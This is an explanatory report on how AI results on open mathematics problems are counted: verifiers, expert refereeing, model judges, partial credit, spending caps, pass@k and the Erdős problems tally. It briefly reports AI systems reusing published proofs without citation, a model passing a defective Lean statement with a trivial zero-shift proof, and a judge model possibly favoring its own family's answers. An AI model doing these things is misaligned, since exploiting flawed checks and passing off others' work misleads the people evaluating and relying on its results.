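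Epoch AI tests each verifier on variants of the problem with known solutions, but some verifiers still turn out to be unsuitable. The two problems it withdrew that month for this reason asked for a surface with many singularities (points where it isn't smooth) and for an algorithm that recognizes a certain class of knots. In June, Epoch AI had already found that the surface verifier couldn't handle one of the ways a model might describe its answer, so a model could have solved the problem and still failed the test.

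Verifiers can also produce false positives, since some accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof. For example, mathematicians believe that factoring certain very large numbers within a set time requires a general breakthrough. A program that factors them probably contains one, but a few successes don't prove that its method always works. Daniel Litt, a mathematician on the editorial board, warns in Epoch AI's commentary that some verifiers may test for something weaker than the problem requires or have a flaw that a model can find. Epoch AI adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

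Verifying a solution also doesn't show who had the idea. Until September 2026, Epoch AI credited AI only if it had solved a problem autonomously, and otherwise marked the problem as solved by humans. In August 2026, a team using AI solved a long-standing question about the group M₂₃, one of the exceptional objects in the classification of finite groups. One team member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions, so Epoch AI recorded a human solution. A day later, it provisionally credited AI with a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668 × 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Three people and Anthropic's Claude had worked on the matrix.

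On 16 September Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for problems where AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and it relabeled several earlier solutions. It suggests counting these joint solutions as AI solutions if an analysis needs a yes or no. This choice can more than double a count. For example, a collection with three autonomous solutions and four joint ones would have 3 AI solves under the old rule and 7 under the suggested one.

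### The highest possible score

Some of the 50 problems probably have no solution that a verifier could accept. The object may not exist, or it may be too large for a computer to check. Epoch AI combined rough guesses about each problem and estimated that the unsolvable share is very likely at least 10% and probably below 40%. That gives a range for the score of a perfect solver:

- If 10% are unsolvable, 5 problems are out of reach and the highest possible score is 45 of 50, or 90%.
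- If 40% are unsolvable, 20 problems are out of reach and the highest possible score is 30 of 50, or 60%.

A model with 15 solves would score 30% on the full list but between 33% and 50% on the solvable problems. Nobody can give the exact figure without knowing which problems are impossible. A plateau at 60% could mean that the models had stopped improving or that they had solved every solvable problem.

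One of the problems amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. When Epoch AI included it, mathematicians had no consensus on whether a disproof was possible. A counterexample would also have to come in a form the verifier can test, so even a correct disproof might not pass.

Epoch AI makes one exception to this ceiling. It counts a problem as solved by AI if an AI proves that the object doesn't exist and mathematicians accept the proof, even though no verifier can confirm it. A test that lets models prove or disprove each statement in Lean mostly avoids the ceiling, because the maximum score is 100% unless some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms.

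Verifiers cost little to run but a lot to write, because mathematicians have to turn each question into something a program can test. Epoch AI sells access to its verifiers to recover part of the cost. Requiring a verifier also limits which mathematics enters the count. The collection leans toward combinatorics and number theory, and its problems call for concrete objects or algorithms, which Epoch AI suspects may suit AI especially well.

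### Expert referees

Many research results are written proofs that no simple program can check, so mathematicians normally rely on referees. First Proof, the project that uses solved but unpublished research problems, began in February 2026 without formal refereeing. It published ten problems and left participants to discuss their answers online. The organizers soon found that some answers were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department.

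OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and at first thought six of the answers were probably correct. After commentary from the organizers and analysis by other mathematicians, OpenAI decided that the answer to problem 2 was wrong, which left five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that these five have a high chance of being correct and that experts were still reviewing several others. For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts. A count like this is a developer's estimate of how many answers referees would accept, and it can rise or fall as reviews arrive.

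For the second round, the organizers ran the tests themselves and recruited thirty specialists as referees. Four AI systems produced 39 answers to ten problems (one system failed to return an answer to problem 6 for technical reasons). The organizers replaced the systems' names with random animal names. Two or three referees then read each answer, giving the greatest weight to correctness, and the organizers combined their reports into one of four grades:

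1. Essentially flawless.
2. Minor revisions, meaning a few errors that are easy to correct.
3. Major revisions, meaning a flaw that would take significant work to repair.
4. Reject, meaning that the strategy isn't clearly salvageable.

The first two grades counted as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions mattered, and some referees asked where to draw it. The organizers told them to imagine a mathematician in the field making the correction, and to call the revision minor if they would trust the result without anyone reviewing it.

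Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. Two more received an answer that needed major revisions, so a rule that also counted those answers would have given a total of nine. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which is in metric geometry.

These seven problems are the combined total for four systems, and a single system may have solved fewer. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got "six or seven" basically right. Suppose two systems each solve five of ten problems. Their combined total is five if they solve the same problems and ten if they solve different ones, even though each system's own score is five in both cases.

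A proof could also pass this round despite poor scholarship. The organizers had ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof should get at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. On problem 2, three systems passed by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them reused even the labels in Schwartz's proof without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would have flagged a human author for plagiarism.

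Referees are good at finding errors that look convincing on the page. One answer to problem 3 relied on a false lemma that was said to follow from published work. The referees constructed a counterexample and found that the cited sources didn't appear to contain the result. Such errors take time to find because, as the referees often remarked, the AI systems wrote out routine steps in detail and rushed through the hardest ones.

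Careful reviewers still miss mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for checking papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. Under First Proof's rule, such a preprint would pass or fail depending on how obvious the repair was.

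The biggest drawback of refereeing is how much work it takes. With two or three referees per answer, 39 answers require 78 to 117 reports, and 4,000 answers would require 8,000 to 12,000.

The third round, in October 2026, had five systems and ten new problems. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the referees this time scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Negative scores were meant to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they had no correct answer. ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls GPT-6 Astra many times, solved 9 of 10. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved 7, and the other three systems solved 4, 3 and 0.

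MerLean solved 4 of the ten problems and Siege solved 3, but Siege declined to answer five. Siege was therefore right on 3 of its 5 answers (60%), and MerLean on 4 of its 10 (40%). If each correct answer scored 1 and each wrong one −1, Siege would total 1 and MerLean −2. A plain solve count ranks MerLean higher, but a mathematician who has to check the answers might prefer Siege.

First Proof (2026) found adequate citations in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 answers. If the rules had required adequate citations for a pass, the model's score would have been at most 4 instead of 7.

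### Model judges

Language models can review thousands of proofs without the need to recruit human reviewers. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same 82 unsolved problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. GPT-5.6 Sol and three Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, then each judged all 574 answers, producing 2,296 reviews.

A judge first lists what a full solution must establish. It then checks the assumptions, the decisive steps and any supporting calculations, and may redo some of the calculations. It must assess the argument as written, without supplying any missing lemma itself.

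GPT-6 Astra did best with every judge, but its count depended heavily on which judge checked the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 15 of them, Kimi K3 accepted 13, and the other two judges accepted 9 each. The average is 11.5 of 82, which gives the headline rate of 14.0%. For the same answers, the count is 8 (9.8%) if all four judges must accept an answer and 15 (18.3%) if only one must.

GPT-5.6 Sol accepted more answers from the two OpenAI models than any other judge did, and fewer from every other model. For example, it accepted 3 of Kimi K3's answers, while the other judges each accepted between 5 and 7. It may favor proofs written in the style of its own model family, or it may be better at telling good proofs from bad ones. Deciding between these explanations would require expert verdicts on the same answers.

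Even the 14.0% could mislead in a report about mathematics. In Qwen3.8-Max's reviews, GPT-6 Astra solved 8 of the 36 physics problems but only 1 of the 46 mathematics problems (2.2%). Li and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the problem selection, which favored broad, old conjectures in mathematics, such as Goldbach's, and narrower extensions of known work in physics.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of four judges misses a certain kind of error 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all four miss it in 0.2⁴ of cases, or about 1 in 600. If they all miss the same errors, the rate stays at 1 in 5. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a proof of a conjecture from 2022 in which OSVerify had caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by OpenAI's tools found nothing wrong, but OSVerify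 then found another error that broke it. The three reviews may have missed this error because the reviewers were so closely related to the model that wrote the repair.

Testers can measure a judge's error rates by having experts grade some of the same answers. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) does this for proofs submitted to a mathematical challenge, comparing human verdicts with those of three models. Li and colleagues haven't yet done this for their test, but they recommend a sample that includes unanimous solves, disagreements and unanimous rejections. The sample needs rejections because false negatives occur only among rejected answers.

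### Counting partial progress

A model that fails to settle a conjecture may still prove something useful about it. OpenProblemBench therefore divides partial results into three grades. A trivial result is an easy special case or a standard application of known methods. A nontrivial result covers a meaningful family of cases, improves a bound or removes part of the difficulty. A breakthrough overcomes a central obstacle but leaves the problem unsolved.

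For example, one problem concerns an estimate for the number of ways to put arrows on the edges of a network so that every point has as many arrows coming in as going out. The question is whether the error vanishes as the number of edges at each point grows, however large the network is. GPT-6 Astra found a bound on the error that doesn't depend on the network's size, and all four judges called the problem solved. Qwen3.8-Max proved a version that still limits the network's size relative to the number of edges at each point. As a judge, Qwen3.8-Max graded its own answer as nontrivial partial progress.

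The four judges' verdicts on GPT-6 Astra show how much the total grows as the rule loosens:

| What counts toward the total of 82 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Solved or breakthrough | 17 | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| Solved, breakthrough or nontrivial | 77 | 62 | 73 | 65 |
| Solved or any partial result | 82 | 82 | 82 | 81 |

Including nontrivial results raises the average score across judges from 14.0% to 84.5%. Including trivial ones as well raises it to almost 100%, because nearly any competent attempt proves some special case. The total therefore depends mostly on where judges draw the line between trivial and nontrivial, and they draw it in different places. Kimi K3 graded 20 of the answers as trivial, while GPT-5.6 Sol graded 5 as trivial.

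Partial credit can also change which model looks better. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7.0% of the problems on average and Kimi K3 solved 6.1%. If each breakthrough or nontrivial result earned half a point, Kimi K3 would lead 40% to 35%.

Even a test without partial credit can let incomplete answers into the count. Problem 3 in First Proof's second round asked for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality always holds. The mathematicians who set it had proved the inequality only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected it holds up to 1/3. One AI system proved it for values of the form 1/*k* and 2/*k* and found counterexamples for nearly every *p* above 1/3. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so the answer passed, although the question is still open for most values below 1/3. The 372 results in OpenAI's October release also include both full solutions and special cases, so they aren't all resolved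 problems. Testers can report such work as a separate number, with the grade definitions and the judge's name beside it.

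## Setting limits on money, time and attempts

A model usually solves more problems when it may spend more on each one, so a solve rate depends on the budget the testers set. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, resolved 30% of the 492 OEIS conjectures with a cap of $50 per attempt. Judging by what its solutions cost, it would have resolved at most about 11% with a cap of $3, and might have resolved 36% with a cap of $200.

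### The OEIS conjectures at two budgets

Adamczewski gave each model one attempt at each of the 492 conjectures that Gemini had selected from the encyclopedia, and capped each attempt at $50 and 72 hours of working time. An attempt ended when a proof or disproof passed the check or when the agent reached a limit, usually the spending cap. With a cap of $200, a run on the full set could cost $98,400 per model, so Adamczewski used the higher cap only on a random sample of 100 conjectures.

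| Model | All 492, $50 cap | Random 100, $200 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% (147 conjectures) | 36–41%, depending on the agent |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 36–41%, depending on the agent |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 28–29%, depending on the agent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not run | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not run | 44% |

The ranges come from three versions of the agent. The basic version had only the simple tools described earlier. Another could also search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, dated up to 2022. The third could hand parts of the work to subagents, store notes in a permanent memory and keep a to-do list. Neither addition raised the scores noticeably, though on 100 conjectures an improvement of three or four points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

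The papers may have been little help because few of them discuss these conjectures. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Even when a paper cites the sequence, it may not mention the conjecture. Gemini had also been told to avoid famous problems. Adamczewski concludes that most of the 492 conjectures have probably received little attention, so the 30% applies to questions that few people had seriously tried to answer.

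The count of 147 depends slightly on which program checked the proofs. Adamczewski used a checker called SafeVerify and later rechecked all of Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator, an independent checker. Comparator rejected the submissions for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because of a limit on the checker's computing resources, not the model's. With these changes, the count is 147 − 5 + 2 = 144, or 29%.

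AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 of the same 492 conjectures. Its developers told Adamczewski that these cost roughly $10 each on average, about the same as Opus 4.8's successes. However, Google released the model inside AlphaProof Nexus about three months before Anthropic released Opus 4.8. Reviewers also confirmed the Lean statements of all 44, whereas Adamczewski took the statements as they were. One proof accepted this way concerns a conjecture that two sequences are the same apart from a shift. The Lean statement defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the model proved it for $3 by choosing a shift of zero.

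### Ten points for ten times the money

A run with a $50 cap also shows roughly what a lower cap would have given, because Adamczewski recorded how much each attempt had spent when it succeeded. One can estimate the solve rate at $20 by counting the conjectures the model resolved for $20 or less each. The estimate is imperfect because the agents can check their remaining budget, and an agent with $20 might work differently from one with $50.

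On these curves, the solve rate rises by something like ten percentage points each time the spending is multiplied by ten. As a formula, with *R*(*x*) as the solve rate in percent at a cap of *x* dollars:

*R*(*x*) ≈ *R*(50) + 10 · log₁₀(*x*/50)

Each doubling of the cap adds about 3 points. The formula predicts that Opus 4.8, which started from 30% at $50, would reach 33% at $100, 36% at $200 and 40% at $500.

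If each tenfold increase in budget adds 10 points, going from $50 to $200 should add 10 · log₁₀(4), or about 6 points. The best score rose by 14 points, from 30% to 44%, but most of the discrepancy disappears when the comparison uses the same model and the same conjectures.

The 44% comes from Claude Fable 5, a newer model that Adamczewski did not run at the $50 cap. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ran at both caps, gained about 7 points, and Opus 4.8 gained between 6 and 11.

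The random 100 were also slightly easier than the full set, at least for Opus 4.8. Adamczewski mentions 35 conjectures that Opus 4.8 resolved at $50 and Fable 5 resolved at $200. Fable 5 only attempted the random 100, so all 35 must be among them, and Opus 4.8 resolved at least 35% of the 100 at $50. Opus 4.8 scored at most 41% on the same conjectures at $200, so the higher cap added no more than 6 points. At least six of Fable 5's 44 solutions cost more than $50, so it would have scored at most 38% with the lower cap, and the $200 cap added at least 6 points. Both gains fit the predicted slope.

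The curve seems steeper for small amounts. Adamczewski lists the 100 most expensive of the 153 conjectures that either model resolved, and the cheapest on the list cost about $3. Opus 4.8 can therefore have resolved no more than 53 conjectures, or 11% of the full set, for less than that. Rising from 11% at $3 to 30% at $50 is roughly 15 points per tenfold increase in spending, so "ten points" is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

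Adamczewski saw no clear plateau by $200 and expects larger budgets to push scores past 44%. The straight line must bend somewhere, since at ten points per tenfold increase in budget, Fable 5 would need about $80 million per conjecture to reach 100%. Adamczewski estimates that the best models would resolve about 216 of the full 492 conjectures at $200, up from 147 at $50. That increase reflects both a larger budget and a newer model. At the same slope, the larger budget alone would take Opus 4.8 to about 177.

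### Which differences between models are real

A model's score would change somewhat with a different selection of similar problems. The standard error, which is about half the 95% margin of error used earlier, measures the typical size of this change. It is 2.1 percentage points for Opus 4.8's 30% on 492 conjectures and 5.0 points for Fable 5's 44% on 100. If two separate scores have standard errors *a* and *b*, the standard error of their difference is √(*a*² + *b*²). A difference of less than about twice that could easily be luck.

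| Comparison | Difference | Standard error of the difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at $50 | 4 points | 2.9 points | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at $50 | 8 points | 2.8 points | 2.9 |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at $200 | 1 point | 7.0 points | 0.1 |
| Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at $200 | 15 points | 6.7 points | 2.2 |

By this rule, Opus 4.8 beat Gemini 3.5 Flash, but its lead over GPT-5.5 might be luck. However, the calculation assumes the models attempted different problems. They attempted the same 492, so a better test uses only the conjectures that exactly one of the two models being compared resolved.

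GPT-5.5 resolved at most 13 conjectures that Opus 4.8 missed, because Adamczewski reports that the models settled 160 across all of his runs and Opus 4.8 settled 147 of those. GPT-5.5's 26% is about 128 conjectures. If 13 of them were ones Opus 4.8 missed, then both models resolved about 115, and Opus 4.8 resolved about 32 that GPT-5.5 missed. If the models were equally good, each of the 45 conjectures that only one of them resolved would be like a coin toss, and a split as uneven as 32 to 13 would happen less than 1% of the time. If GPT-5.5 resolved fewer than 13 that Opus 4.8 missed, the split is even more uneven.

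The four-point lead is probably real, even though the simpler calculation couldn't establish it. The main reservation is that many of the conjectures are related, so their outcomes aren't independent.

There is no such argument for ranking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol above the other, since they finished one conjecture apart. Both were 2 to 8 points ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a lead Adamczewski doesn't consider a qualitative jump.

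### What a failed attempt shows

In 2013 Zhi-Wei Sun made a conjecture about the numbers 2^*k* − *k* for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let *a*(*n*) be how many of these numbers it takes to produce every possible remainder on division by *n*. Sun conjectured that *a*(*n*) is always less than 2(*pₙ* − 1), where *pₙ* is the *n*-th prime. This is false for *n* = 550,172, where *a*(*n*) is at least 17,135,927 and Sun's bound is at most 17,135,926. The disproof cost $56 in the run with the $200 cap, so the same attempt would have counted as a failure with a $50 cap.

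A failed attempt shows only that the model found no acceptable solution before the limit. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The standard example is a test of light bulbs that ends after 1,000 hours with some still burning. Those bulbs last at least 1,000 hours, but the test can't show how much longer.

Censoring by a spending cap makes solutions look cheaper than they are. Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost $10 on average, but none could cost more than $50, because the cap would have ended the attempt. If three conjectures would cost $5, $40 and $500 to resolve, the average success costs $22.50 under a $50 cap and about $182 under a $1,000 cap, although the model and the conjectures are the same. The median cost across all the conjectures, including the unsolved ones, is more informative. Opus 4.8 failed on 70% of them, so the median conjecture costs more than $50 to resolve.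 We don't know how much more, and the model may be unable to resolve some conjectures at any cost.

Problems that a model failed to solve can be solved soon afterwards. In the Erdős test, GPT-6 Astra's official run left 66 of the 68 conjectures unresolved at $300 each. Epoch AI's list of solutions shows that by 29 October 2026 people had solved 17 of the 68, with or without AI. So 15 of the 66 conjectures that the run left unresolved had a solution within about three months.

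### Dollars, tokens and hours

How much work a dollar limit allows depends on prices as well as on the model. Adamczewski and Bloom tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI had published its prices, so they calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at a recorded $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572.

They corrected for this by recalculating the cost of every attempt and counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the real prices. The disproof of Erdős's sum conjecture cost $405, so it dropped out of the official score. The failures needed no correction, since an attempt that fails with $550 would also have failed with $300. But the agent had paced itself using a budget tool that understated its spending. When it had really spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. An agent that knew it was almost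 out of money might have hurried to finish a proof.

Price cuts create a similar problem when testers compare scores from different months. If a developer halves its prices, a $50 cap buys twice as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write). On the OEIS slope, an unchanged model would then score about 3 points higher. Testers can allow for this if they record token counts as well as cost.

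Time limits matter less at these budgets. GPT-6 Astra's two official solutions took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247, or about $15 an hour. At this rate, an attempt would use up $300 in 20 hours and would reach the 72-hour limit only with a budget above $1,000.

Other groups set their limits in other units. Tsoukalas and colleagues ended each Erdős search after 3,000 episodes, where an episode is one session in which a model edits the proof and reads Lean's output. OpenAI describes its October results in hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Without token counts, readers can't plot these results on the same curve as the OEIS runs.

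### Several attempts and pass@k

Testers can also give a model several attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The standard way to estimate it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), which used it on programming problems.

The obvious way to measure pass@3 is to make three attempts and see whether one of them works. But this gives only a yes or a no for each problem, so the result is very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the successes, *c*, and calculate

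pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* attempts, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts that all failed. The fraction is the share of picks that contain no success.

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three attempts, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only failures. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%, while pass@1 is 20%.

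Calculating 1 − 0.8³ from the 20% success rate gives 49%, but this shortcut gives answers that are too low on average. Suppose the true chance of success is 50%, so that pass@2 is really 75%, and the testers make only two attempts. They will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives estimates of 0%, 75% and 100% for these outcomes, with a weighted average of 62.5%. The formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, with a weighted average of 75%.

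Pass@*k* can make an unreliable model look reliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of 50 successes in 200 attempts, where pass@1 is 25% but pass@10 is about 95%. A solve rate is hard to interpret unless the testers also report *k*.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the attempts are independent and *n* is reasonably large compared with *k*. The ten copies of Gemini inside AlphaProof Nexus share their unfinished proofs, so they count as one attempt, not ten. The 62.5% from Jenne and colleagues' three passes is also not a pass@3, because each later model could read the earlier failures.

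Tsoukalas and colleagues made 100 independent attempts with their simplest agent on each Erdős statement that their full agent had solved. They then divided the attempts into groups of 1, 3, 6 or 10 and counted a group as successful if any attempt in it succeeded. Larger groups succeeded more often, but with diminishing returns. For example, if 50 of the 100 attempts succeed, the formula gives a pass@3 of 88% and a pass@10 of over 99.9%, so the seven extra attempts add only about 12 percentage points.

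For a set of problems, pass@*k* is the average over the problems, and one attempt at each isn't enough to calculate it. A model that scores 30% with one attempt per problem might have a 30% chance on every problem, in which case four attempts at each would raise its score to 76%. Or it might always solve the same 30% and never the rest, in which case four attempts would still give 30%.

The OEIS results look much more as if the models could solve a fixed group of conjectures and few others. If the three models that ran on the full set had succeeded independently, with the same chance on every conjecture, they would together have resolved 293 conjectures, about 60% of the set. All of Adamczewski's runs, including those at $200, settled only 160. Two more attempts at $50 by the other models added at most 13 conjectures to Opus 4.8's 147, or 2.6 percentage points. By the slope above, tripling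 the budget of a single attempt would have added about 5 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the other two models were weaker than Opus 4.8. Repetition seems to matter more on the harder Erdős conjectures, since GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them in only one of three attempts.

Repeated attempts also need an easy way to find the one that worked, such as checking proofs in Lean. If referees grade the proofs, they may have to read ten for every problem, most of them wrong, to calculate a pass@10 score.

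### The cost of a solution with failures included

The cost of a solution can mean the cost of the successful attempt alone, or it can include the failed attempts. In the OEIS runs, the successful attempts cost an average of $6 for GPT-5.5, $9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and $10 for Opus 4.8. Someone who wants new solutions also has to pay for the failures, because nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed.

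Opus 4.8's 147 successes cost about $1,470 in total. If all 345 failures reached the $50 cap, they cost another $17,250, bringing the total to $18,720, or about $127 per solution. The true figure is lower if some attempts reached the time limit before the $50 cap.

| Model at the $50 cap | Conjectures resolved | Average cost of a success | Highest possible cost per solution, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
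| Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 | $10 | $127 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 128 | $6 | $148 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About 108 | $9 | $187 |

GPT-5.5 had the cheapest successes, but Opus 4.8 was probably the cheaper way to get solutions because it failed less often. In general, if *s* is the average cost of a success, *L* is the cap and *p* is the solve rate, then a solution costs at most

*s* + *L* · (1 − *p*)/*p*

The factor (1 − *p*)/*p* is the number of failures per success. It is 2.3 for Opus 4.8 on the OEIS conjectures and 33 for GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős test, where 66 attempts failed and 2 succeeded. The two successes cost about $230 each. Including the failures at $300 each, the cost per solution was about $10,000, the figure Adamczewski and Bloom give. Their additional attempts brought the number of resolved conjectures to five, but the compute for all attempts cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000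 per conjecture.

The average cost per solution also understates the cost of the last few. Suppose raising Opus 4.8's cap on the full set from $50 to $200 raised its score by 6 points, as the slope predicts, which is about 30 more solutions. The other 315 unsolved conjectures would each cost another $150, or $47,250 in total. Each additional solution would therefore cost about $1,600, more than ten times the average at the lower cap. A tester who only wants to compare models may prefer to spend that money on more problems.

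Published costs often leave out failed attempts. Tsoukalas and colleagues report a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem for their nine Erdős results, but acknowledge that this isn't the full cost of discovery, because they ran the agent on all 353 statements to find the nine. If every statement had cost $300, the search would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per result. The failed attempts may well have cost more than $300 each, since they ran to the 3,000-episode limit.

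For OpenAI's ten August results, even the cost of the successes is unclear. The earlier figure of $200 each is correct only if the $2,000 covers all ten, but Willison (2026) read the $2,000 as the maximum for each problem, which would allow a total of up to $20,000.

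## Counting AI solutions to the Erdős problems

The best-known tally of AI solutions is based on erdosproblems.com, Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős's questions. Anyone can try any problem on the list with any model as often as they like, and people mostly report only their successes. In a benchmark, by contrast, every model gets the same problems and budget.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two of the most active users of AI on the site, began giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The model made little progress when it recognized a problem as unsolved, so they learned to make problems sound easier. Price also gave each answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until a solution seemed to work. Each success found this way adds one to the tally, regardless of how many problems,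 prompts and rounds of checking came before it.

### What "open" means on the site

Bloom began collecting the problems in 2023 because it was hard to keep track of which ones had been solved. Erdős wrote more than 1,000 papers, and the problems and their solutions are scattered across the literature. In a disclaimer on the page of an open problem, Bloom explains that its status reflects the site owner's current belief, and that the problem may be solved in a paper Bloom doesn't know about.

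Sawhney and Sellke (2025) write in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that, in practice, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Sawhney had spent time on problem #490 as a graduate student before finding that somebody had solved it decades earlier, in a paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't identify the problem.

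In February 2026, Bloom explained that the site takes each problem's status from a community wiki that others can update (Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). Bloom still sets the green or red mark on each page by hand. The status and the mark usually agree.

"Unresolved" also covers several kinds of problem. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* reports that the database listed 645 unresolved problems on 17 October 2026. Of these, 593 were completely open. Another 40 had labels such as "falsifiable", meaning that a finite counterexample would disprove the conjecture. The other 12 had labels about what can be proved from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. Three of the 12 are independent of ZFC, so they can't be proved or disproved from those axioms. Willems counts these three as unresolved, but one could argue that the independence results settle them as far as possible.

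### Ten literature finds announced as solutions

In October 2025 Sawhney and Sellke asked GPT-5 to search the literature for solutions to all the Erdős problems listed as open. In each prompt, they gave the model a link to the problem or a screenshot of it and told it to look for a solution despite the "open" label. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke, who worked at OpenAI, then announced that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others.

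Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, turned this into a claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found papers, unknown to Bloom, that already solved the problems. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized. Part of the trouble was the phrase "found solutions", which The Decoder calls ambiguous because it can mean locating a solution in a paper or working one out.

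The later write-up by Sawhney and Sellke gives a more careful account:

- GPT-5 located published solutions to ten problems.
- It found noteworthy partial results in the literature for ten others.
- The search led to the correction of a misprint in one problem's statement.
- GPT-5 also had a new idea for #848, which settled that problem when combined with earlier suggestions from three people on the site.

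Counting only new solutions reduces the ten to zero, or to one if the joint solution of #848 counts. The model did succeed at searching the literature, though. The site still had 685 open problems at the end of that month, so the model had found complete solutions in the literature for about 1.4% of the list.

Some of these papers would have been very hard to find with a search engine. The solution to #515, a question about integrals along a path, follows from a more general theorem in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The solution to #1043 is a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German.

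After this episode, Bloom, Tao and others began reporting failed literature searches on the problem pages. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. It is soft because another search may still find one.

An AI proof can easily be mistaken for the first solution to a problem, as happened with #333. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted an AI proof that he and Price believed was the first fully autonomous solution of an Erdős problem no human had solved. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. In early January, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

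A model can also reproduce a published proof without citing it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes a case outside the Erdős list. Two researchers asked GPT-5 for the smallest number of parity checks (linear conditions) that can define a certain kind of code. After several wrong attempts, the model proved a lower bound. The researchers later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published exactly the same proof almost three years earlier. GPT-5 Pro, when asked afresh, found Alon's paper.

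### The community wiki's categories

Tao started a wiki page that records AI contributions to the problems by type. Scientific American reported that AI tools helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved between October 2025 and early 2026, mostly through literature searches.

The page is no longer updated, and its latest data are from 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* counted the problems in each category:

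| Category | Problems | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | No significant human involvement, and no comparable result found in the literature |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | No significant human involvement, but somebody found a comparable result afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | No significant human involvement, and a comparable result was known beforehand |
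| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | AI searched for earlier or related work |
| Formalization | 184 | Somebody formalized a proof or result with AI |
| Rewriting | 9 | AI helped with the exposition |
| Computation | 3 | AI helped with calculations |

Several solve counts are possible from the same page. The strictest is 57. Including the other two categories without significant human involvement gives 118, and adding the collaborations gives 234. These two totals are upper limits because one problem can appear in several categories. Adding up all eight categories would wrongly give 507, almost as many as the 544 problems in the database that anyone had resolved by the end of June.

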